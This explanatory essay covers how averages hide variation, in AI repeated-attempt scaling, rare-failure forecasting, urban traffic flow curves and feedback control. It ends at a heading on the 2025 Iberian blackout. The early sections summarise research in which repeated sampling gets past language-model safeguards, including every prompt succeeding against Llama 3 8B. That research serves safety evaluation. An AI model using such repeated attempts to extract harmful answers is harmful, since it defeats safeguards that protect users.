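The same mathematics applies to AI models that make several attempts at each task. Suppose a model's average success rate on a large set of tasks is 10% for a single attempt. If every task has a success chance of 0.1, the model will solve 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of the tasks when it gets ten attempts at each. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, ten attempts will still solve only 10%.

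The average would be enough if the model tried ten different, randomly chosen tasks once each, because the chance of at least one success would be 65% in both cases. Differences among tasks matter when the model attempts the same task several times, much as differences in frailty matter because the same person faces the risk year after year.

Real sets of tasks usually lie between these extremes. Earlier experiments found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate after k attempts per task often falls as a power of k. Once a model has solved most of the tasks, this quantity is close to the fraction still unsolved. If it falls as k^(-b), making ten times as many attempts divides that fraction by 10^b.

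Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why this pattern is puzzling. For a single task with success chance p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially and so eventually faster than any power of k. They confirmed this exponential decline for individual tasks, using 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts that test models' safeguards.

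Their theorem locates the cause in the distribution of success chances across tasks. The aggregate follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). (The "only if" part requires mild regularity assumptions.)

After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the tasks whose success chance is well above 1/k, and has probably not solved those well below it. The unsolved fraction is therefore roughly the fraction of tasks with a success chance under 1/k. If the density of tasks with success chance p is C × p^(b − 1) near zero, that fraction is (C/b) × k^(−b), a power law in k. An exact calculation changes the constant but not the exponent.

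If success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, b is 1 and the unsolved fraction is 1/(k + 1), which falls to about 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. If the density is proportional to p^(−1/2), more tasks are nearly impossible and b is 1/2. About 9% of tasks are still unsolved after 100 attempts, and getting down to 0.9% takes 10,000. The same effect explains the earlier frailty example, where each person's chance of survival fell exponentially but the surviving share of the population fell only as 1/(1 + H).

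The theorem also explains why attempts to get past the safeguards of one model, Llama 3 8B, were an exception. They succeeded on every prompt within the permitted number of tries. No group of nearly impossible prompts remained to slow the aggregate curve, so the success rate rose faster than a power law would allow. If some tasks are truly impossible, the curve instead levels off below 100%.

For large numbers of attempts, b and C are enough to forecast the aggregate, but they depend on the tasks that are hardest to measure. A task with no successes in 100 attempts might have a success chance of one in 200 or one in a million. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the single-attempt success rates, using the share of tasks with no successes to determine how much of the curve lies near zero. On synthetic data with a known exponent, the relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting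 a line to the aggregate results. Fitting a line would have taken roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much computation to reach the same accuracy. The forecast still depends on the chosen family of curves being about right for tasks the model has never solved.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Average safety scores can hide opposite changes that cancel out, and can also miss a danger because the test is too small. If users send independent queries and the model answers each once, the true average failure rate is enough to calculate the chance of at least one failure, but that rate is hard to estimate. Suppose one query in 10,000 always causes a failure and the others never do. A test of 900 queries has about a 9% chance of including such a query, and otherwise it records a failure rate of zero. A deployment of 90,000 queries will include nine on average.

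Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by estimating its probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if the model's first answer is harmless. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability p for every test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular unwanted output.
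2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/n to forecast the highest probability among n deployment queries.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, predicts such a line for many distributions, though not all. Suppose one test query in 100 has a failure probability above 0.03%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1.8%. The negative logarithm of the probability has halved, from about 8 to 4. If the line continues, it halves again for each further factor of ten, which gives about 14% for the top query in 10,000 and 37% for the top query in 100,000.

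Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries seeking dangerous technical information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close.

A forecast based on the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, which assumed that the scores followed a bell curve, underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten scores. One reason is that on a bell curve, each tenfold increase in rarity raises the score by less than the one before. The score that one query in 100 exceeds is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and further factors of ten add only about 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.5, while the straight line adds the same amount each time.

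The mean and standard deviation depend mostly on ordinary queries, so a larger test doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the extremes. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often queries would exceed a high failure probability. As the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the average error rose from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude for the bell-curve forecast and fell from 0.84 to 0.76 for the line.

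All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users find new uses for a model or attackers adapt to it. Their simulated deployments were also at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests, while a popular model may answer billions of queries.

A shared distribution may not be enough either. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. They identify two ways this can happen:

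- The scores may curve away from the line as queries become rarer.
- The test may lack a rare kind of query that appears in deployment. In an artificial experiment, one kind of prompt made up 0.32% of the total, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

When the forecast uses the top ten scores, sampling noise tends to push it in the other direction. This may be why the line underestimated less than half the time in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

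Schwarzer and Niekum also trained models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. In the artificial experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the worst failures much less likely. A gentler version reduced the error about threefold on the toxic prompts. But better forecasts do not guarantee a safer model. Without a safeguard against raising the risk, training reduced the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest failure probability from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks the part of each training signal that would raise a query's risk score.

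Measuring the probability for each query can take many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. When each model gave a single answer, choosing the most likely word at every step, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%, a difference in risk under repetition that their equal single-answer scores did not show.

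To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common. They sample from the altered model and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but requires access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a method for estimating rare behaviours without that access.

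Slightly rewording a request without changing its meaning can shift the probabilities by several orders of magnitude. A test can therefore be unrepresentative if it covers the right requests but not the ways people phrase them. Angell and colleagues accurately forecast the worst-case risk for requests outside their test set, but they split 7,725 reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both the test set and the simulated deployment. Forecasting the risk from entirely new requests would be harder.

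## How a city-wide traffic curve arises and when it breaks

In some cities with thousands of roads, mean density predicts mean flow surprisingly well, even though it did not determine mean flow on two roads.

Traffic engineers call a stretch of road between two intersections a link. For a whole network they compute two averages, giving longer links more weight:

- average flow Q = sum of (flow on each link × its length) / total length of all links
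- average density K = number of vehicles in the network / total length of all links

Multiplying Q by the network's total length gives the distance that all the vehicles together cover in an hour, and dividing Q by K gives their mean speed. The macroscopic fundamental diagram (MFD) is the curve relating Q to K. With a reliable curve, engineers can judge how well a network is working from its vehicle count alone, and may be able to improve its performance by limiting how many vehicles enter.

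### Yokohama's tidy curve

Geroliminis and Daganzo (2008), in *Existence of urban-scale macroscopic fundamental diagrams*, report a field experiment covering about 10 square kilometres of central Yokohama. When they plotted speed against density for single detectors, the points scattered widely, but averages over all the detectors fell along one smooth curve with almost no scatter. A fixed detector measures only the traffic around it, so they also collected data from vehicles moving through the area.

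The curve depended on the streets and their signals rather than on who was travelling where. Flow peaked at the same density for different patterns of trips, at different times of day and on different days. Average trip length was also roughly constant, so the number of trips completed per hour was proportional to average flow. Mean density was therefore enough to estimate both average flow and the rate of completed trips.

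Averaging cancels some of the noise in individual readings. *Properties of a well-defined macroscopic fundamental diagram for urban traffic* (Geroliminis and Sun, 2011) later analyzed data from about 500 detectors, measuring density by occupancy, the share of time that a vehicle is over a detector. At a given occupancy, the flow at a single detector typically varied by about 20% of its mean, while the network's average flow varied by only 3–4%. If the detectors' errors had been independent, averaging 500 of them would have cut the variation to about 0.9%, so some of the errors must have been shared.

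Cancelling noise does not help if the vehicles are arranged differently, as on the two roads. To see what else Yokohama needed, write the average flow as a sum over occupancy levels:

average flow = sum of (share of detectors at each occupancy × average flow of those detectors)

If the share of detectors at each occupancy is the same at two moments, and detectors at a given occupancy measure the same flow both times, the average flows must be equal. Geroliminis and Sun tested whether these shares were the same whenever average occupancy was the same. They chose four levels of average occupancy, from 15% to 45%, and found five moments at each level during one weekday. For example, the average was about 35% at both 10:55 and 19:50. At each level, statistical tests found no significant difference between the moments in how occupancy was distributed across the detectors.

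Yokohama's congestion was far from even, although Daganzo had originally proposed that an MFD requires evenly spread congestion. In heavy traffic, the variance of occupancy was four to five times what it would have been if vehicles had been positioned at random. A model in which each link's load depended on the next link downstream came much closer to the observed distribution. But the unevenness was repeatable. At a given mean occupancy, the variance was about the same whether a peak was building or clearing, so measuring it would have added little to a forecast.

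The tests covered only one day, but the small scatter in the average flow is what one would expect if the distributions repeated.

### One density, many flows

Data from real cities are limited, so Mazloumian and colleagues simulated what happens when the distribution does not repeat. Their network was a 30 by 30 grid of intersections joined by 1,800 one-way links, each 200 metres long. Every signal gave 30 seconds of green in a 66-second cycle. Vehicles leaving at one edge re-entered at the opposite edge, which kept the mean density constant. Each run began with the vehicles spread evenly, and at every intersection each vehicle went straight or turned with equal probability.

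They ran the simulation 500 times at each density, for three simulated hours.

| Mean density (vehicles/km) | What happened to the mean flow |
|---|---|
| Below 30 | Settled at a steady value that differed little between runs |
| 35 | Reached its highest level, with a negligible chance of collapse |
| 45 | After three hours, spread almost evenly from 0 to 600 vehicles/h across the runs |
| 60 | Averaged 500 vehicles/h after one hour, 250 after two and less than 100 after three |
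| Above 120 | Fell to zero very quickly |

At 45 vehicles per km, the mean density after three hours is almost no help in predicting the flow. Measuring the vehicles' positions at the start would not have helped much either, because all the runs began with traffic spread evenly and diverged mainly through chance turns. The positions became useful only once some parts of the grid had filled up.

The collapse spreads through full links. A vehicle waiting to enter a full link holds up everyone behind it, including drivers who want to take the other exit. Mazloumian and colleagues found this detail essential. When they let the traffic leaving each link split smoothly between both exits, the simulated city switched abruptly from free flow to gridlock at a particular density, which is unrealistic.

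Each full link blocks the two links that feed it. At high densities, a blocked link loses about 700 vehicles per hour, the most it could discharge during its green time. Two blocked links therefore lower the mean flow across the network's 1,800 links by about 0.8 vehicles per hour. In the simulations, mean flow fell almost linearly with the number of full links, at about this rate at high densities and somewhat faster at lower ones. Gridlock can occur at a mean density of 45, out of a maximum of 140, when about a third of the links are full and the rest are almost empty.

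Knowing the spread of traffic across links, as well as its mean density, removes most of the uncertainty about flow. Mazloumian and colleagues measured this spread as the standard deviation of the number of vehicles per link. Among moments with nearly the same spread, flows at each mean density differed by no more than 50 vehicles per hour. The relationship between flow, mean density and spread also held when they sent between 5% and 50% of the vehicles towards a central destination, and when the number of vehicles grew quickly.

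They caution that this does not directly give engineers a way to control traffic, because the spread changes over time and the density that gives the highest flow changes with it. An engineer who knows the current mean and spread can estimate the current flow, but needs a law for how the spread will change before choosing a target density.

### Loops on Minnesota's freeways

In the grid, the same density could lead to different flows by chance, but on the freeways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul, the differences follow a pattern. Geroliminis and Sun (2011), in *Hysteresis phenomena of a Macroscopic Fundamental Diagram in freeway networks*, plotted average flow against average occupancy through the day. The points traced clockwise hysteresis loops, with lower flow as congestion cleared than at the same occupancy as it built up. The gap reached nearly 20%.

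The table compares moments before and after the height of the morning peak on 22 May 2007. Flow is in vehicles per detector per five minutes, and variance measures how unevenly occupancy was spread across detectors.

| Detectors | Times | Mean occupancy | Mean flow | Variance | Share of flow gap due to distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 7:15 and 8:50 | 12.3% and 12.2% | 331 and 286 | 34 and 63 | 46% |
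| Whole network | 7:25 and 8:25 | 13.6% and 13.6% | 334 and 301 | 55 and 69 | 36% |
| Main routes into the centre | 7:15 and 9:00 | 14.3% and 14.4% | 384 and 313 | 22 and 56 | 31% |
| 100 most congested | 7:30 and 8:25 | 24.0% and 24.2% | 374 and 341 | 119 and 120 | 6% |

One cause of the loops is that traffic is more unevenly distributed while congestion clears than while it builds. In the morning, trips start around the edge of the city but end at a few places near the centre. Early in the peak, many detectors are therefore close to the occupancy that gives the highest flow. Later, more of them are well above or well below it. In Yokohama's dense street grid, drivers can switch to less crowded streets, which helps congestion develop in a similar way each time. Minnesota's drivers mostly stay on a congested freeway because the nearby streets are even slower.

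The other cause is that individual detectors record less flow at the same occupancy while congestion is clearing. Some record the back of a queue as it passes, where traffic is between two steady states. Others are at bottlenecks whose capacity dropped when traffic broke down, in one case by 17%, from about 4,200 to 3,500 vehicles per hour. These cases noticeably affect the average because they occur at many detectors at about the same time.

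To separate the two causes, Geroliminis and Sun recomputed the sum over occupancy levels, using the earlier distribution of occupancies and the flows that detectors later recorded at each occupancy. The actual flow was 46 vehicles lower at 8:50 than at 7:15, and the recomputed flow was about 21 vehicles above the 8:50 value. The change in distribution therefore accounted for 46% of the gap, and lower flows at individual detectors accounted for the rest. In all twelve pairs of times they analysed, the distribution accounted for less than half of the gap.

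In the last row of the table, which covers the 100 most congested detectors, the mean and the variance are almost identical at the two times, yet the flow is 9% lower at the second. This is the table's strongest evidence against repairing the forecast with a measure of spread. The mean and variance together, which worked so well in the simulated grid, are not enough to predict the flow at these detectors.

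#### The same queue growing and shrinking

A loop can also arise without any change in how drivers behave at a given density. *Hysteresis Behind A Freeway Bottleneck With Location-Dependent Capacity* (Hammerl, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens on a single road with a bottleneck at its end. Vehicles arrive faster than the bottleneck lets them through while a queue is growing, and more slowly while it is shrinking. Flow inside the queue equals the bottleneck's capacity either way, so the road's average flow is lower while the queue is shrinking, even with the same number of vehicles on the road.

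If a 10 km road has the same flow curve as the two roads and a bottleneck that lets through 1,200 vehicles per hour, traffic in the queue has a density of 70 vehicles per km.

- While the queue grows, 1,500 vehicles per hour arrive, at a density of 25. With a 2 km queue, the road holds 340 vehicles and its average flow is 1,440.
- While the queue shrinks, 600 vehicles per hour arrive, at a density of 10. With a 4 km queue, the road again holds 340 vehicles, but its average flow is 840.

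Vehicles leave the road at 1,200 per hour in both cases. If the vehicle count is high enough to show that there is a queue, it is therefore enough to forecast the exit rate, but not the average flow along the road.

Hammerl and colleagues prove that the loop can also form a figure eight, clockwise at the top and anticlockwise at the bottom. This can happen, for example, if arrivals rise faster than they later fall, because vehicles are then spread more evenly along the road as the peak ends. Data from two California highways confirmed that anticlockwise loops occur and indicated that a road that narrows gradually produces less hysteresis than one that narrows suddenly.

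### Why balanced congestion is unstable

The simulated grid became uneven even though demand was uniform. The two-bin model shows why in the simplest possible setting. Gu and Saberi (2019), in *Network traffic instability in a two-ring system with automated driving*, describe two identical ring roads, each of length l. Whenever vehicles reach the junction between the rings, a fraction p of them switch to the other ring. If k₁ and k₂ are the densities and q(k) is the flow at density k, then

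- rate of change of k₁ = (p / l) × [q(k₂) − q(k₁)]
- rate of change of k₂ = (p / l) × [q(k₁) − q(k₂)]

The two rates add up to zero, so the mean density stays constant. Equal densities are always an equilibrium, because each ring then sends the other as many vehicles as it receives. This balance lasts only if small differences in density do not grow.

Flow in a ring is highest at a critical density. Below that density, a ring with a few extra vehicles has a higher flow, so it sends out more vehicles than it receives and the imbalance shrinks. Above the critical density, the fuller ring has a lower flow because its vehicles are moving slowly. It therefore sends out fewer vehicles than it receives and becomes even fuller.

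The imbalance stops growing if the emptier ring becomes uncongested and its flow falls to match the fuller ring's. The results below are for the two roads' flow curve, which peaks at 30 vehicles per km and reaches zero at 150.

| Mean density (vehicles/km) | Flow while the rings are balanced (vehicles/h) | Densities after they separate | Flow after they separate (vehicles/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,800 | 30 and 30 | 1,800 |
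| 45 | 1,575 | 20 and 70 | 1,200 |
| 60 | 1,350 | 10 and 110 | 600 |
| 75 | 1,125 | 0 and 150 | 0 |

Above 30 vehicles per km, the same mean density therefore has two equilibrium flows, but only the lower one is stable. The curve for the whole system splits into two branches, and the lower branch reaches gridlock at 75 vehicles per km, half the density at which a single ring would jam.

The separation can also be hard to detect early. Suppose each ring is 1 km long, a tenth of the vehicles switch at each pass, and the densities start at 46 and 44. The difference doubles about every 14 minutes, but the mean density stays at 45 throughout. The average flow stays at exactly 1,575 for the first 54 minutes, because both rings are on the same straight part of the curve, so an operator watching only the two averages would get no warning during that time. Once the emptier ring's density falls below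 30, the average flow drops, reaching about 1,240 within another half-hour. At a mean density just below 30, by contrast, a small imbalance would halve about every three and a half minutes.

This instability can produce clockwise loops. When traffic builds up quickly, the rings are still nearly balanced and the flow is high. By the time traffic eases, the imbalance has grown, so the flow is lower at the same mean density.

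The direction of the loop depends on where vehicles enter. Zhang, Garoni and de Gier (2011), in *A comparative study of Macroscopic Fundamental Diagrams of arterial road networks*, simulated an 8 by 8 grid with morning and afternoon peaks. When vehicles could enter and leave anywhere, the loops ran clockwise. When they could enter and leave only at the edges, and the signals adjusted themselves to even out the traffic, anticlockwise loops appeared at high density. During one afternoon peak, the mean density was the same at 13:25 and 15:40, but the flow was 18% higher at 15:40. Earlier, the edges had been crowded and the centre fairly empty, but by 15:40 the vehicles had spread out. In each case, the unevenness of the density also formed a loop, in the opposite direction, since the density was more uneven when the flow was lower.

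When Zhang and colleagues held demand constant, the same grid did settle onto a well-defined curve, even when twice as much traffic ran from west to east as in other directions. This took up to six hours, longer than a rush hour normally lasts. The curve was higher under signals that evened out traffic than under a widely used signal system, so an MFD measured under one system may not apply after a city switches to another.

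The two-bin model leaves out drivers who choose their route to avoid congestion. Their choices tend to shift traffic from the fuller area to the emptier one, which makes hysteresis less likely. Automation alone may not have this effect. Gu and Saberi simulated individual vehicles and found that, when many of them switched rings, automated cars that did not cooperate while merging made the network unstable at a lower density than human drivers did. Cooperative merging largely eased the instability but never eliminated it.

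### Slow recovery and two stable states

Real speed data suggest another reason congestion can outlast the demand that caused it. *Modeling Multistability and Hysteresis in Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Jung and Eom, 2025) analysed GPS speeds from Seoul, Chengdu, Seattle and New York, counting a road as congested when its speed was abnormally low for that road. As the number of congested roads just downstream increased, a free-flowing road's chance of becoming congested rose linearly, and a congested road's chance of recovering fell steeply.

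They built these two findings into a model of epidemic type. If θ is the number of congested roads downstream, then in each short interval

- a free-flowing road becomes congested with probability β₀ + β × θ
- a congested road recovers with probability μ₀ × ξ^θ, where ξ is less than 1

For example, if ξ is 0.2, each congested road downstream cuts the chance of recovery by 80%.

Suppose every road leads to two others, spontaneous congestion is negligible (β₀ is close to zero) and β is 0.4 times μ₀. If recovery did not depend on neighbouring roads, congestion would always die out. With ξ at 0.2, the outcome depends on how many roads are congested at the start. If fewer than about 34% are, the network clears. If more are, congestion grows to cover about 90% of roads. Of two cities with the same streets, drivers and demand, one could therefore stay clear and the other mostly congested indefinitely.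 This is called multistability, and it occurs here only if ξ is below about 0.28.

These figures come from an approximation that ignores clustering. In simulations on a grid of 900 road segments, Jung and Eom also found hysteresis, but the free-flowing state broke down sooner than the approximation predicted. Local clusters of congestion probably explain the difference. The speed data cannot fully establish the mechanism, because a shared cause, such as a large event, may keep neighbouring roads congested without one holding back the other.

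### How common are well-behaved curves?

Most methods for estimating an MFD fit a single curve through all the data, which can mislead when there is a loop. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration and uncertainty quantification of macroscopic fundamental diagrams*, demonstrate this with a simulated network of 70 roads. The fitted curve ran through the middle of the loop, so it underestimated the rate of completed trips while congestion was building and overestimated it during recovery. They then fitted an upper curve for the build-up and a lower one for the recovery. The gap between the two curves corresponded to a loss of about 15% in the network's capacity. Loops were larger when demand was higher, and smaller when signals adapted to the traffic. Ma and colleagues note that even in Yokohama, the average flow differs by up to 10% from its mean at some densities.

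The general shape of the curve is common. Ma and colleagues use a standard formula that earlier researchers had tested on 107 regional networks in 41 cities. But a formula can capture the typical shape even when individual readings scatter around it, so those tests do not show that all 41 cities have curves as tidy as Yokohama's.

*Thermodynamic phase transitions reveal the resilience structure of urban traffic congestion* (Olmos, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It covers 46 cities in Latin America and the Caribbean during the COVID-19 pandemic, when travel fell and rose much more than usual. Olmos compared daily trips to workplaces with the total length of traffic jams. An S-shaped curve explained more than 80% of the variation in 31 cities and 70–80% in another eight. Most of the exceptions were Brazilian cities with long social disruptions. The curves relate daily traffic jams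 to travel, so they do not directly test the relationship between flow and density.

Olmos also used detector data from eight cities, including London, Los Angeles, Paris and Taipei. In all eight, the share of congested lanes followed an S-shaped curve as typical density rose. The share rose fastest at a density below the one that gave the highest average flow relative to capacity, so jams can spread quickly through a city while its total traffic flow is still rising. Jams spread more abruptly in some cities than in others, and Olmos points out that this difference can be large even between two cities with the same average congestion.

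These smooth curves are weak evidence against hysteresis because Olmos grouped readings by density or travel level before fitting, which averages together the periods when congestion was building and clearing. The model also treats road segments as independent, so it leaves out queues that spread from one segment to the next. Olmos acknowledges that adding such interactions between segments could account for hysteresis.

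The available cities are not a random sample either. *Learning to Learn the Macroscopic Fundamental Diagram* (2025) explains that measuring an MFD takes many detectors across the entire network, whose readings are prone to errors and bias. Olmos chose the eight cities from more than 40 because their detectors were dense enough and their records complete. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2009 study of Toulouse that also found clear loops on city streets.

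Dividing a city into districts can help where one curve does not fit the whole. Saeedmanesh and Geroliminis (2013) split Sydney's unevenly loaded network into more uniform parts to find an MFD in each. But a smaller area does not always give a cleaner curve. In Minnesota, the loops were slightly larger on the main routes into the centre than in the network as a whole.

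## Holding an average on target while the parts drift apart

A controller can often keep an aggregate on target with only a rough idea of how it behaves, by measuring it repeatedly and correcting whatever error appears. This is feedback. Suppose a quantity m grows in proportion to itself, at a rate a, and also responds to an input u that the controller chooses. Writing m′ for its rate of change:

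m′ = a × m + u

An engineer who wants to hold m at 1, and believes that a is 0.1 per minute, could apply a constant input of −0.1. If a is really 0.15, m reaches about 31 after half an hour. If the engineer also subtracts the current error, so that u = −0.1 − (m − 1), m settles at about 1.06 despite the same wrong belief about a. Adding a term that accumulates past errors would remove the remaining 0.06.

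Feedback corrects an error the same way whether it comes from a bad model, a change in the weather or a faulty part, so a crude model can be good enough. But feedback corrects errors only in the quantity it measures.

### Two parts under one controller

Let m be the mean of two parts that follow the same law and receive the same input:

- x₁′ = a × x₁ + u
- x₂′ = a × x₂ + u
- u = −k × m

Averaging the first two equations gives m′ = (a − k) × m, so the mean goes to zero whenever k is greater than a. Subtracting one from the other gives an equation for the gap between the parts, d′ = a × d. The input has cancelled out, so the gap grows as e^(at) whatever the controller does. With a at 0.1 per minute and k at 0.5, parts that start at 1.5 and 0.5 move as follows:

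| Minutes | First part | Second part | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | −1.3 | 0.02 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 3.7 | −3.7 | 0.00 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 10.0 | −10.0 | 0.00 | 20.1 |

An operator watching only the mean would think the controller was working perfectly. If a were −0.1 instead, the gap would shrink to 0.05 in half an hour, and holding the mean at zero would be enough to bring both parts to zero.

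Control theory has three terms for what separates these cases:

- A system is observable if the record of measurements and inputs is enough to work out the state of every part.
- It is detectable if anything the record leaves undetermined dies out by itself.
- It is controllable if the available inputs can take the parts from any starting state to any other in a finite time.

The two parts are neither observable nor controllable through their mean, whatever the sign of a. When a is negative, they are still detectable, and the gap between them shrinks to zero even though the controller cannot influence it. A controller that measures only an aggregate can work with much less than full observability, as long as the hidden differences shrink.

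Engineers check these properties with matrices. They write the system as x′ = Ax + Bu, where x lists the states of the parts, and the measurement as y = Cx. If the two parts have rates a₁ and a₂, A has those rates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, B is a column of two ones, and C is the row (½, ½). With two states, the system is observable exactly when the matrix with C as its first row and CA as its second has a non-zero determinant. It is controllable exactly when the matrix with columns B and AB does. The determinants are

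- observability: (a₂ − a₁) / 4
- controllability: a₂ − a₁

Both are zero for identical parts, but neither is zero if the rates differ at all.

### When the parts have different rates

In principle, then, a controller can learn more from the mean of two unlike parts than from the mean of two identical ones. The mean gives one equation for the two unknown states, and its rate of change gives another, because the faster part contributes more to that rate. Solving them gives

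x₁ = 2 × (a₂ × m − m′ + u) / (a₂ − a₁)

and x₂ is then 2m − x₁.

A common input can also steer both parts. Suppose the parts grow at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per minute and start at 0.5 and −0.5, so the mean is already zero. The controller gives both a sudden push of 1.08, moving them to 1.58 and 0.58. Over the next ten minutes the slower part grows 2.7-fold and the faster one 7.4-fold, so both reach 4.30. A push of −4.30 then takes both to zero. The spin echo is similar in that its pulse puts the fast spins behind just far enough to catch up.

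The controller had to let the mean rise from zero to 4.30 before it could close the gap. The simple rule u = −k × m can't close it. If both rates are positive, stability requires k to be above a₁ + a₂ and also below 2a₁a₂ / (a₁ + a₂), which is always smaller, so no value of k works. With k at 1 and the same two rates, the gap grows at about 0.15 per minute. The mean grows with it but is only about 2.5% as large, so it could easily be mistaken for noise. To succeed, a controller must estimate both parts from the history of the mean and act on those estimates.

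The estimates involve dividing by a₂ − a₁, so they get worse as the parts become more alike. An error of 0.01 in the measured rate of change shifts the estimate of x₁ by 0.2 when the rates are 0.1 and 0.2, and by 2 when they are 0.1 and 0.11. The pushes also get larger. With rates of 0.1 and 0.11, closing the same gap in ten minutes takes a first push of 10 and a second of −28.6, more than most equipment could deliver or withstand. The controller also needs accurate values for both rates.

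More parts make the problem harder. To find the states of ten parts from a single moment, a controller needs the mean and its first nine time derivatives, and each differentiation amplifies the noise further. The determinants become proportional to the product of the differences between all 45 pairs of the parts' rates, so one matching pair makes them zero. In a fleet of thousands of similar devices, many pairs will nearly match. A test on paper may therefore show that the average reveals the state of every part when no real instrument could recover those states.

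### Steering a crowd with one input

Ensemble control is the study of steering a large, sometimes infinite, collection of similar systems with a single common input. Designers usually look for an input that works across the whole range of rates without measuring each member's state, as the spin-echo pulse does for spins. If two members obey the same linear law, a common input can't remove any part of their difference that the law preserves or amplifies.

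Interactions among the members can remove that difference. If each of the two parts also moves towards the other at a rate c times the gap, the gap d follows d′ = (a − 2c) × d, and it shrinks whenever c is more than half of a. *Control of multi-agent systems* (Piccoli, 2023) describes the Cucker–Smale model, which is often used for flocks of birds. Each bird adjusts its velocity towards the others', and the influence between two birds at distance r is 1 / (1 + r²)^β. If β is below 1/2, influence fades slowly enough with distance that all the birds' velocities converge. The adjustments cancel in pairs, so the flock's mean velocity never changes, and in the long run the mean is enough to predict every bird's velocity.

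Another option is to act directly on only a few members. Piccoli points out that even a central controller may be unable to reach every agent in a large group, and reviews these "sparse" controls. One approach divides the population into a few controlled leaders and many uncontrolled followers. The members no longer all receive the same input, but this is still much easier than steering everyone.

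### Thermostats that move together

Electricity grids are a practical test of both arrangements. Supply and demand have to match from moment to moment, and engineers have long studied whether broadcasting a signal to many air conditioners, refrigerators or water heaters could help by shifting their total consumption. Each device has its own thermostat that keeps the temperature near its target, so the hidden differences that matter are in when each one runs.

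Suppose 10,000 air conditioners each draw 3 kW when running. Each one cools its room steadily from 21°C to 20°C in 8 minutes, then stays off for 12 minutes while the room warms up again. If the units are at random points in their cycles, about 40% are running at any moment, and the total demand is close to 12 MW, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 MW. To cut demand modestly, the operator raises every thermostat by half a degree, so that each room cycles between 20.5°C and 21.5°C.

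- Units running in rooms below 20.5°C stop immediately, and the total halves to 6 MW.
- The other running units stop over the next four minutes. No unit restarts before minute 6, so for two minutes the total is zero.
- The units then restart close together. At minute 18, 80% of them are running and the total is 24 MW, twice the normal load.

If all the units were identical, the total would keep swinging between zero and 24 MW every 20 minutes. Shortly before minute 13, it passes through 12 MW, the same reading as before the signal, but it is about to double. Total power therefore fails the matched-aggregate test. To forecast total power, the operator needs to know roughly how many units are on and off at each temperature. A model can estimate this from the record of past signals without tracking individual rooms.

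The swing dies down because rooms differ in size and insulation, so some units cycle faster than others and the units gradually fall out of step. If the cycling frequencies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of s times the mean, then after n average cycles the main component of the swing has shrunk to e^(−(2πns)²/2) of its original size.

| Spread of frequencies (s) | Swing left after 1 cycle | After 3 cycles | After 5 cycles |
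|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 99% | 93% | 82% |
| 10% | 82% | 17% | 1% |

With a 10% spread, the total returns to nearly steady after an hour and a half, and the average number of running units again predicts the near future well. The hidden differences between units make the aggregate easier to predict, but they do not prevent the first rebound, and another sudden signal would synchronize the units again. Raising the thermostats gradually over several cycles causes much less bunching.

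An operator can ignore individual rooms because each has its own working controller. Local voltage control was much weaker on the Spanish grid in April 2025.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a factual report that October and its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the slides that accompanied the final report, describes the event as Europe's first blackout caused by overvoltage. The panel found that several weaknesses, rather than a single root cause, combined to let voltages rise until protection systems disconnected generators.

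All the generators on the European grid turn in step at close to 50 cycles per second (50 Hz), and the frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation anywhere in the system. Voltage, by contrast, depends mainly on the local balance of reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle without doing useful work. Nearby voltage falls when equipment absorbs reactive power and rises when equipment supplies it. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (Wang, Montanari and Motter, 2026) explains that a frequency disturbance can therefore spread across the whole grid while a voltage problem stays in one region.

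#### What operators could see beforehand

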